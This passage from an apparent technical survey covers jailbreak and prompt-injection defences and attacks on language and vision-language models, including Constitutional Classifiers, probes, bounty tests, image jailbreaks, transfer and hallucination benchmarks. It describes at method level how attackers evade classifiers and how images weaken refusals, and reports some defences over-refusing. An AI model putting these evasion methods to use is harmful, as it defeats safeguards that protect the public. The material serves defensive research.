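In those cases, the attack has no effect on the classification. In all other cases, the proof assumes the attacker can choose the classification. This is the right way to obtain a certificate that holds for any attack, and like the image certificate, it requires only that the model give a clear majority on the original prompt.

The published theorem contains an error. The margin is the gap between the winning label's share of the votes and the other label's. The attacker can move up to 1 − ρ of the votes from the winning label to the other, so the proof requires a margin above 2 − 2ρ. The theorem as stated requires only a margin above 1 − 2ρ.

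The difference matters a great deal at Cheng and colleagues' recommended setting, where the model sees 70% of the tokens. A single changed token then appears in 70% of the selections, so an attacker who controls those selections controls the majority. This rules out a certificate against even one changed token, yet Cheng and colleagues report a median certified radius of 8 tokens and averages of about 15 at this setting. Their discussion also gives SmoothLLM's certified accuracy as 4.2%, but their results table lists that figure as a radius.

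Under the proof's condition, a certificate against one changed token requires hiding more than half the tokens. If the model sees only 10% of them, the certificate can cover at most about six changed tokens, not the 28 the paper reports. At that setting, the model scored 34.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 67.9% when it saw 70% of the tokens. The method can still support a valid certificate, but only for small changes and with much lower accuracy.

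Other defences, instead of voting, use a separate filter to screen prompts before they reach the model. Theorists have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some models have harmful prompts that no filter with much less computing power than the model can distinguish from harmless ones.

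## Experiments on defences against hostile text

The theorem about filters shows that any weak enough filter lets some harmful prompts through, but not how hard it is for an attacker to find one. Experiments can measure this. Researchers have tested four main kinds of defence: training a model on attacks, training it to lose its internal representations of harmful content, training it to reason about its rules before answering, and surrounding it with separate classifiers. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published detailed results from testing classifiers against thousands of hours of attacks.

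### Adversarial training

Adversarial training takes the worst-case loss as the quantity to reduce. With θ standing for the model's parameters, the developer looks for

min over θ of E[ max L(f_θ(x′), y), over x′ in S(x) ]

When x is a harmful request, y is a refusal and S(x) contains disguised versions of the request. An attack algorithm searches S(x) for the version that the model is least likely to refuse. The developer adjusts θ so that the model refuses it, and the search starts again on the changed model. Training must also include harmless requests, because a model could otherwise score perfectly by refusing everything.

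The search is slow for text. An algorithm can't alter a word by a tiny amount to see whether the loss rises, so it has to try many substitutions, and *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the cost often impractical. Continuous adversarial training instead changes the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts its tokens. If e is the embedding of the prompt, the algorithm looks for

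max L(f_θ(e + δ), y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a few steps in that direction usually produce a damaging perturbation δ. Latent adversarial training perturbs activations deeper in the model in the same way, so the developer doesn't need to know a prompt that causes the failure.

When ε is very small, the developer can skip the search and penalise the size of the gradient instead. At that scale the loss is almost linear in δ and can rise by at most ε·‖∇L‖, so the penalty has nearly the same effect as adversarial training. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes such penalties as usually needing less computation but sometimes being less effective against targeted attacks. This is consistent with the linear approximation being accurate only close to the original prompt.

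Most altered embeddings don't correspond to any text a person could type, so it isn't obvious why training on them should help against real prompts. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) studies a much simpler case, linear transformers that learn regression problems from examples in the prompt, and proves an upper bound on their error under attack that falls as the radius ε used in training grows. The bound also depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. Adding a penalty based on these values gave real language models a better balance between jailbreak resistance and usefulness, though the proof doesn't extend to them.

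Adversarial training mainly protects against the types of attack used in training. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a model trained on hand-written prompt injections may fail on unseen ones even in the same scenario, so Google trained Gemini on a much broader range of attacks and scenarios. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* proposes giving the hardest attacks more weight in the loss instead of averaging over all attacks equally. Neither change helps much if the training attacks all lack some feature that a later attack has.

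### Internal representations and reasoning about rules

A defence can also target the harmful content itself, whatever prompt led to it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, cite short-circuiting, a method that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024 under the name circuit breakers. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy. Let h₀(x) be the original's activations on a text x and h(x) those of the copy in training. In outline, the losses are

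harmful text: max(0, cos(h(x), h₀(x)))

harmless text: ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Training therefore pushes the copy's activations away from the original's on harmful text, while keeping them the same on harmless text. If an attack gets the copy to start a harmful answer, the copy no longer produces the activations it needs to continue, and its output tends to become incoherent.

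The developer doesn't have to foresee how an attacker will word the prompt, but the training texts must still cover the harmful content, and the model may represent a chemistry lecture and a dangerous recipe in similar ways. The loss also rewards a change in activations, which is only a proxy for safe output. An attacker can search for a prompt that produces harmful text through activations that the training did not change.

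To train a model to reason about its rules, the developer typically shows a model the written rules together with a request and has it write out how they apply. A second model picks the good examples. The developer then removes the rules from the prompt and trains on the reasoning and the answer, so that the finished model can recall the rules without being shown them. Reinforcement learning can follow, with rewards for refusing harmful requests and for helping with harmless ones. Cunningham and colleagues mention TARS, a 2025 system by Kim and colleagues that adjusts the amount of computation to the complexity of the request.

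Reasoning can help a model recognise a disguised request or a harmless question that sounds dangerous. However, it uses extra tokens, and the same model also reads the hostile text. If that text misleads the model about what the user wants, its reasoning may start from a wrong premise.

### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025

A separate classifier has an easier task than the model it guards because it only has to recognise harmful content, not be helpful as well. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built a system with two of them. They wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate examples of each. They then translated and paraphrased the examples, rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, and fine-tuned language models on the results to make the classifiers. One classifier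 checks the user's input. The other checks the output as the model produces it, estimates after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer if the estimate crosses a threshold.

The defence was aimed at universal jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of harmful questions in a field. An untrained person who wants to make a weapon needs many correct answers and can't tell which ones are wrong. If each of ten necessary answers had an independent 60% chance of being right, all ten would be right only 0.6% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attack that works on one question may well work on the next, which is why the defence focused on universal attacks.

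In the main test, 183 active participants tried to get a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate that this took 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so "over 3,000 hours" is the cautious figure. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. The best participant, counting all attempts together, got answers that matched the unguarded model's detail on six questions.

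The system in this test refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, too much for a usable product. The much lower figures that people usually quote, 0.38 percentage points more refusals and 23.7% more computation, come from a later version with a different constitution that covered only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues tested that version with automated jailbreak attempts, including styles absent from its training. Attacks succeeded 86% of the time against the unguarded model and 4.4% against the guarded one. A similarly improved version covering all four kinds of weapon refused about 1.74% of traffic. The paper therefore reports no version that both faced 3,000 hours of human attacks and added only 0.38 percentage points of refusals.

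In February 2025, Anthropic held a public demonstration in which people tried to jailbreak a guarded model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people passed at least one of the eight questions, over about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The demonstration was in some ways easier than a real attack, because participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

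### The 2026 system

Further attacks on the two-classifier design showed that a classifier given only the output can miss harmful content whose meaning depends on the question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the output together with the conversation that led to it.

This improved detection but used 50% more computation than the old pair, because a larger model had to read every output. Screening in two stages reduced the computation. A lightweight classifier reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a better one. Its threshold can be low because a flag leads only to a second check, and it passed on about 10% of traffic.

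The final system replaces the lightweight classifier with a linear probe on the guarded model's activations. The model already computes these, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

A probe that scores every token is prone to false alarms from single odd tokens. In training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore average its score z over the last 16 tokens:

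z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −2 each, the average is about −1.4, still on the harmless side. The deployed system uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, which serves the same purpose with less memory.

Another difficulty is that each training exchange has only one label, while the probe has to judge it from the first token on. An exchange that turns harmful halfway through has a harmless first half, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for treating that half as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues weight the loss at each position by

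wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ), summed over all positions s

If two positions score −3 and 2, the second receives 99.3% of the weight, so a low score early on adds almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same rule puts most of the weight on the most confident false alarm, which is appropriate because one alarm is enough to cut off an answer.

When the probe's score crosses a threshold, the system calls a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. The combination beat either part alone on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. Two defences that each miss 10% of attacks together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss the same attacks. The probe's scores were less correlated with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores were with each other. Cunningham and colleagues chose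 the weights for this comparison using the test data, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

In the tests with people, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a serious failure of the defence if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attack queries | Serious failures | Failures per 1,000 queries | Share of production traffic refused | Extra compute (old design = 100) |
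|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage screening | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system went through about 1,700 hours of attacks. Its one serious failure took 30 hours to find, and no attack got answers to all eight questions at half detail. Anthropic measured the 0.05% refusal rate by running the system silently on a month of real traffic. The probe sent about 5.5% of that traffic to the second stage, which cleared more than 99% of what it received.

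Cunningham and colleagues compare this 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, which makes the improvement look larger than it was. The 2025 figure is the increase in refusals over an unguarded model in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals, and Anthropic noted that it was not statistically significant. In the 2026 comparison, the old design refused 0.073% of traffic, so the final system cut refusals by about a third and computation by far more.

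### Thirteen failures against two

The exchange classifier failed at less than half the rate of the old design, but 2 is a very small number of failures. Suppose that the two systems really had the same failure rate per query. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, so each of the 15 failures had a 24.5% chance of being one of its own. The probability that it would have two or fewer is

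Σ C(15, j) · 0.245ʲ · 0.755¹⁵⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0, 1, 2 ≈ 0.25

A gap at least this large in the new design's favour would therefore arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The same calculation for the final system, with 1 failure in 198,000 queries, gives about 15%. Pooling all three newer systems gives 8 failures in 993,000 queries and a probability of about 4.5%. The pooled result is better evidence that reading the question with the answer helps, although it treats three different systems as one.

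The calculation also treats queries as independent, but one person may send thousands while refining a single attack, so the real uncertainty is greater. The conditions changed too. The old design guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4. For the last two systems, Anthropic raised the top reward, replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with their marking schemes. Those changes probably made the attackers more effective, in which case the table understates the improvement.

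Bounty programmes can miss universal jailbreaks. Participants in the programme for two-stage screening found five serious failures but no universal jailbreak. Expert attackers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using substantial effort and automated tools. The programme measured only what its participants could do in the time they chose to spend. Cunningham and colleagues report only programme results for the final system, so its better score may not hold against the same experts.

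### Testing against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) examined 12 recently proposed defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections and found all 12 vulnerable to adaptive attackers. Many evaluations use a fixed list of known attacks, so a developer can tune a defence until it stops everything on the list. The score then shows how well the defence handles attacks that predate it. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) observes that a detector that scores 10% better on a fixed benchmark is typically no harder for an adaptive attacker to evade. It also cites an earlier study by Zhan and colleagues, in which adaptive attacks beat each of eight published defences against prompt injection more than half the time.

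For a test to be convincing, researchers need to give attackers a description of the defence, feedback on failed attempts and time to use that feedback, and to report how much effort the attackers spent. They also need to test the system as people will use it. In Anthropic's first bounty programme, one apparent universal jailbreak worked only because a programming error let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had been triggered. Fixed lists of attacks are still useful for checking that an update hasn't reintroduced an old vulnerability.

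*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence set-ups meant to keep secrets from leaking, using an automated attacker that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but ordinary program code that checked each response before delivery let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This result is encouraging for companies that need to protect a password or a customer record, because a program can search for a known string. Dangerous advice has no fixed wording, so a filter for it needs a classifier, which attackers can try to fool.

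### Independent tests in 2026

Independent testers found large differences between developers in how well their models resist jailbreaks. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, combined more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided attacks and ran them against four leading models. It called an attack universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) put the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one by the same method would cost more than $14,000.

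Expert guidance made the attacks much more effective. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that the random attacks produced 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, while half as many expert-guided attacks produced 385 and 231. FAR.AI built the attacks in advance, and its head, Adam Gleave, told The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible, since an adaptive attacker would adjust each attempt after seeing the refusal. FAR.AI treats the test as a minimum standard, and the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) states that meeting it "does not guarantee a secure model".

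The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses attackers who adapt, and it has broken every system it has tested. The Decoder reported that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request that OpenAI had flagged, including tasks with many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report from May 2026 carried by The Indian Express, describes major safety gaps in every leading model the institute has examined.

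Safeguards have become harder to break. In December 2025, UKTN (2025) reported AISI's finding that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase. Protection is concentrated where developers have worked on it. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads AISI's attack team, reported that finding a jailbreak took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. He also found that a model's general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), so there is little reason to expect more capable models to become robust without specific work.

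OpenAI also reports progress in *Path to Astra* (2026), where its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests on an internal set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol had a clean record in FAR.AI's test, but the two tests used different attacks. OpenAI also presents its figure as evidence about training the model itself, whereas its products have classifiers around the model as well. A score for one layer is therefore weak evidence about the whole system, and a low score may overstate the danger.

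### The cost in refusals and usefulness

A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million queries. Some of those refusals are correct, so the rate of mistakes is lower, but mistakes are more common on some topics than others. Sharma and colleagues found that wrongful refusals increased more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. A chemist could therefore find a model much less useful even if the average user notices no change.

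Developers can shift this burden between users. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from people its systems flag as potentially high-risk. This spares most users the extra refusals, but anyone flagged by mistake loses access to legitimate help. FAR.AI's dollar figures don't measure such lost access, since a model that refused half of all chemistry questions would also be expensive to break.

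Evading a defence can also leave the attacker with less accurate answers. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, using two kinds of disguise that attackers had used against the old classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. An attacker who got past the classifiers this way would have received many wrong answers, though the gap between the two results suggests that a better disguise might reduce accuracy less.

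## Experiments on models that take images and sound

Defences developed for text may not protect a model that also takes images or sound. An altered text embedding rarely corresponds to anything a person could type, but almost any small change in an image's brightness gives another valid picture. Gradient methods that work poorly on words therefore work directly on pixels, and also on sound waves.

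Safety training may also fail to carry over from text to images. Developers often train a language model to refuse harmful requests in text and attach an image encoder afterwards. The model receives a picture of a harmful request as different numbers from the typed version, and it may not have learned to refuse those. In *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) put harmful content in the image alone, with no adversarial wording. The attack succeeded in 71% of attempts on InternLM-XC2 and 80% on LLaVA-1.5. Both are open models, whose parameters anyone can download.

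### Robust vision encoders

Many models that take images as input use the image encoder from CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs to give an image and its description similar embeddings. Developers usually leave this encoder unchanged when they connect it to a language model. Every model built this way shares the encoder's weaknesses, but a repaired encoder can replace the old one in all of them.

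Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, made such a repair with a method they call FARE. Let φ₀ be the original encoder, φ the copy in training and x an image. FARE lowers the loss

L(x) = max ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖², over all z with ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Here ‖z − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single number in the image. This is the min-max form of adversarial training, but it protects the embedding instead of a correct label. Each round uses ten gradient steps to search for the altered image z whose embedding is furthest from the original's, then trains the encoder to bring the two embeddings closer. The unaltered image is also one of the allowed z, so training also keeps the new encoder's embeddings of ordinary pictures close to the old encoder's. Two passes over ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

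An earlier method, TeCoA, instead trained the encoder to classify ImageNet's categories correctly under attack. This distorted the embeddings of everything outside those categories. With training at ε = 4/255, accuracy at recognising car models fell from 77.9% to 37.9% with TeCoA and to 63.8% with FARE. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) describes TeCoA's problem as overfitting and proposes using better text descriptions to guide the fine-tuning.

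Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that the new encoder preserves CLIP's matching of pictures to texts as long as the embeddings stay close. The similarity between an image and any text changes by at most

2 · ‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖ / max(‖φ(x)‖, ‖φ₀(x)‖)

If the embedding moves by 5% of its length, no similarity changes by more than 0.1. This doesn't certify robustness to attack, because an altered image could move the embedding further. The ten-step search may miss the worst image.

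Schlarmann and colleagues measured the gain by putting each encoder into LLaVA-1.5 and attacking the complete model. Each score below is the average of two captioning tests and two question-answering tests. ε is the largest change allowed to a pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, so 4/255 means a change of up to four of the usual 256 brightness levels.

| Encoder | Unaltered images | Attack at ε = 2/255 | Attack at ε = 4/255 |
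|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

Using the more robust FARE encoder lowers the score on unaltered images by about 15%, and the stronger attack still removes well over half of the remaining score. An attacker can therefore still spoil the captions, but controlling exactly what they say is much harder. In another test, the attacker tried to make LLaVA produce an exact sentence, such as advice to sell one's stocks, from a picture that looked normal. This worked in all 150 attempts at each strength with the original encoder, but never with the FARE encoder trained at 4/255. The attack used 10,000 steps per image. Schlarmann and colleagues found that attacks with 500 steps succeeded much less often even against the undefended model,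 so a test with fewer steps would have made the encoders look safer than they were.

These experiments test larger changes than the image certificates cover. Changing every number in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image by 4/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 6.1, whereas the example certificate from randomised smoothing had a radius of about 1.9, even with 100,000 noisy copies. However, the result holds only for the attacks that Schlarmann and colleagues tried.

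The paper describes its jailbreak test as preliminary. Without an attack, LLaVA complied with 12 of 40 harmful requests with the original encoder and 13 with the robust one. An image optimised with changes of up to 16/255 raised these counts to 24 and 15, respectively. The robust encoder therefore removed most of this attack's effect, but it did not reduce compliance without an attack, which comes from the language model. With changes of up to 64/255, the count reached 23 even with the robust encoder.

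### Whether image attacks transfer

All these attackers had the model's parameters. Against a closed model, an attacker would have to optimise an image on another model and hope that it transfers to the closed one. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested such transfer on more than 40 open models. Their images always jailbroke the model they were optimised on within 500 steps, whether or not its language model had received safety training. The images did almost nothing to other models, even when those models shared an encoder or a language model with the original, or when one image was optimised against eight models at once.

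Images made to attack one model worked on another only when the two were near-copies. When two models started from identical parameters and one trained on extra data, an image made for the first raised the second's harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the model under direct attack. Images made using eight models closely related to the target were nearly as effective as a direct attack. However, images never transferred to a near-copy whose training had been split into two stages.

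Attacks with simpler goals transfer more easily. Schlarmann and colleagues altered pictures to spoil the captions of OpenFlamingo, another model with a CLIP encoder. The altered pictures also cut LLaVA's score on a captioning test from 115.5 to 25.5. Zhang and colleagues got several models, including Alibaba's commercial Qwen-VL-Plus, to give a caption of the attacker's choice more than half the time. These attacks probably transfer better because a false caption only requires the encoder to represent the picture as something else, while a universal jailbreak has to make a particular language model comply with many requests it would otherwise refuse.

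An attacker can optimise directly on an open model, so poor transfer of attacks between models doesn't protect it. Poor transfer gives a closed model some protection if no outsider has a closely related model. That condition may not hold for a company that lightly fine-tunes a public model and keeps the result private. Schaeffer and colleagues say they have not ruled out transferable attacks, and their 2024 experiments can't show whether attacks transfer between models released since.

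### Describing what isn't there

Models also misread images that nobody has altered. A visual hallucination is a description of something that is likely in text but absent from the image. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, give the example of a black banana. As they added noise to the photograph, the model gave "black" a lower probability and came to favour "yellow" and "green", the colours usually used to describe bananas in text. Models make similar errors with objects that often appear together in the training pictures, so a model may report a chair that isn't there because the image shows a dining table.

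The usual test is POPE, from *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023). It asks questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", half of them about objects that are present. The absent objects come in three sets: random ones, common ones, and ones that tend to accompany what the picture does show, such as skis in a snowboarding scene. The score is usually F1, which combines precision P (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall R (the share of present objects the model confirms):

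F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A model that answers "yes" to everything has P = 0.5 and R = 1, so its F1 is 67% without using the picture. F1 therefore needs to be read together with the share of "yes" answers. Researchers can extract the answer by searching the generated text for "yes" or by comparing the probabilities of particular tokens, and a model may have several tokens for the same word. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) could not verify which method any of the published baselines it surveyed had used, so small differences between papers may come from the scoring rather than the models.

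More robust image encoders made this kind of error more common. In Schlarmann and colleagues' tests, LLaVA's average F1 on POPE fell from 84.5 with the original encoder to 80.8 with FARE trained at 2/255 and 76.3 with FARE at 4/255. An encoder that ignores small changes in an image may also lose real detail, which the language model then fills in.

### Contrastive decoding

Leng and colleagues proposed a remedy that needs no training. The model processes the question twice, once with the real image v and once with a noisy copy v′. Each pass gives every candidate token y a logit, the score that a function called softmax turns into a probability. The method then uses

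softmax[(1 + α) · logit(y | v, x) − α · logit(y | v′, x)]

where x is the question and α sets the strength of the contrast. Whatever the model would say without a clear view should count for less. *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes variants that replace the noisy copy with no image at all or with a misleading instruction.

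Suppose the banana is black and the clear image gives "yellow" a logit of 2.2 and "black" 2.0. If these are the only candidates, the probability of "black" is 45%. With the noisy image, the logits are 2.0 for "yellow" and 0.5 for "black". At α = 1, "yellow" gets 2 × 2.2 − 2.0 = 2.4 and "black" gets 2 × 2.0 − 0.5 = 3.5, so the probability of "black" rises to 75%.

The subtraction can also make a wrong answer more likely. Suppose there is no chair, and the model's logits for the clear image are 2.0 for "yes" and 1.5 for "no". If noise lowers the "yes" logit to 1.0 and leaves "no" at 1.5, the corrected values are 3.0 and 1.5, and the probability of the wrong answer rises from 62% to 82%. The method therefore works only if noise makes hallucinations more likely when the model is already hallucinating.

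Leng and colleagues reported F1 gains of up to 7.4 points on POPE over ordinary random sampling, but their method also included a plausibility rule. This rule discards every token whose probability, given the clear image, is less than β times that of the top token. At their setting of β = 0.1, the rule discards every other token when the top token's probability is above 91%. Sampling under the rule is therefore often the same as choosing the most likely token, and that alone could prevent some errors.

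Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, separated the effect of greedy decoding from that of the contrastive correction. They extended an earlier critique, *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025), which had argued from output statistics that contrastive decoding's gains on the POPE benchmark were misleading. In their captioning tests, greedy decoding without any contrast accounted for most of the reported improvement. When they replaced the contrastive correction with random noise of similar size, the scores stayed the same or rose.

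They also measured how far the correction moved the model's wrong and right "yes" answers away from "yes". If the method worked, it would push harder against the wrong ones. With the noisy-image version, a randomly chosen wrong answer was pushed harder than a randomly chosen right one 52.3% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. A version that keeps only the least informative parts of the image reached 69.1%, so its correction carries some information about which answers are wrong. But on average it moved both groups towards "yes", the wrong answers by 1.61 units of log-odds and the right ones by 3.11. Linear probes could detect from the eighth layer's activations whether the object was present, so the model had information that the correction did not use.

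This is strong evidence against the claimed mechanism, at least for the three methods and three models tested. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey that appeared a month later, still credits contrastive decoding with reducing object hallucination. Before relying on that claim, readers should check whether greedy decoding does equally well, since it needs only one pass through the model.

### MultiTrust-X

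Zhang and colleagues built MultiTrust-X to test whether a remedy for one fault could leave others untouched or make them worse. It has 32 tasks covering truthfulness, robustness, safety, fairness and privacy, and they ran it on 30 models, seven of them proprietary. General ability correlated with the overall trustworthiness score at r = 0.69, which leaves about half the variation in that score unexplained.

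The benchmark distinguishes two types of risk. Multimodal risks arise in tasks that need the image, such as captioning a picture that contains adversarial noise. Cross-modal impacts are changes in how a model handles a text-only task when an image is added. In one such task, a conversation contains people's passwords and an instruction to keep them private, and the user then asks for one. Qwen-VL-Plus refused one such request without an image but revealed the password when the request included an irrelevant image. The table shows how often three models refused.

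| Model | Text only | With an irrelevant image | With a relevant image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 38% | 27.9% | 13% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 51% | 25.7% | 1.5% |
| MiniGPT-4 (Llama 2 version) | 100% | 66.8% | 24% |

The irrelevant images were random noise, blocks of colour and unrelated photographs. Each model received the same text in every condition, so the comparison is good evidence that adding an image during use can weaken behaviour the language model already had.

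Zhang and colleagues conclude that multimodal training can weaken it too, but their evidence for this is thinner. They compared two models built on Llama 2. When the harmful request appeared as writing in an image, MiniGPT-4 refused 79.5% of the time and mPLUG-Owl2 only 14.5%, although mPLUG-Owl2 was better at identifying risks in pictures (81% against 43%). The two models differ in more than the amount of multimodal training, however, so comparing one model before and after that training would be a firmer test.

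Zhang and colleagues compared eight remedies on LLaVA-1.5 and later added their own, RESA-R. All scores run from 0 to 100. "Perception and inference" is the part of truthfulness tested without trying to mislead the model.

| Method | Overall | Perception and inference | Resistance to adversarial inputs | Resistance to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, unchanged | 48.5 | 54.1 | 28.5 | 37.4 |
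| RLAIF-V (training on AI feedback) | 55.4 | 50.4 | 37.3 | 56.4 |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 45.5 | 52.6 | 29.8 | 28.5 |
| FARE encoder | 50.2 | 45.6 | 75.0 | 45.4 |
| SimCLIP (another robust encoder) | 50.1 | 45.3 | 76.4 | 34.6 |
| VLGuard (training on refusals) | 67.4 | 48.0 | 34.4 | 97.6 |
| SPA-VL (training on preferences) | 66.0 | 48.1 | 29.6 | 91.8 |
| ECSO (safety check at time of use) | 50.9 | 51.9 | 31.0 | 59.2 |
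| ETA (safety check at time of use) | 55.5 | 51.1 | 32.1 | 74.1 |
| RESA-R | 69.7 | 41.7 | 76.0 | 99.0 |

All eight existing methods lowered the score for perception and inference, including the two meant to reduce hallucination. RLAIF-V improved basic recognition from 66.9 to 74.6, but its losses elsewhere were larger. The robust encoders improved little beyond what they were designed to improve. VLGuard's gains came partly from refusing too readily, as the model often began with "I'm sorry" even when asked only to identify a risk in a picture.

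The training method also mattered. On the same SPA-VL data, a model trained only on good answers withheld private details from earlier in a conversation 10% of the time, compared with 100% for a model trained on pairs of good and bad answers.

To build RESA-R, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write out reasoning about the risks before each of VLGuard's 2,000 safety answers, trained LLaVA on the result and then installed the FARE encoder. Compared with training on the answers alone, adding the reasoning raised the basic recognition score from 66.1 to 70.0 and left resistance to jailbreaks almost unchanged. RESA-R had the highest overall score of any open model on the benchmark, but the lowest score in the table for perception and inference. The overall average is therefore a poor guide for a hospital that needs a model to read scans correctly.

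With the original encoder, adding 10,000 ordinary examples with reasoning brought the perception and inference score back to 54.5, slightly above that of the unchanged model. Installing the robust encoder cut the score to 45.2. These results suggest that the loss from safety training is largely avoidable, but nobody has yet found a way to avoid the loss from robust encoders.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are among the newest models in MultiTrust-X, and the work on robust encoders used LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo. None of these studies covers the leading models of 2026, which may have different encoders, more safety training on images, and separate classifiers around them. Experiments on the open models show which failures are possible and which remedies conflict, but the failure rates they measured aren't reliable estimates for current products.

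### Audio models

Models that take sound have much the same structure, with an encoder, a connecting layer and a language model. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models*, identify a trade-off in how the encoder represents sound. It can pass on continuous values, which preserve tone and emphasis but give an attacker more room to make small changes. It can also replace each slice of sound with the nearest entry in a fixed list. Small changes then often have no effect because the nearest entry stays the same, but the list may have no entry for information that should affect the answer, such as fear in a caller's voice.

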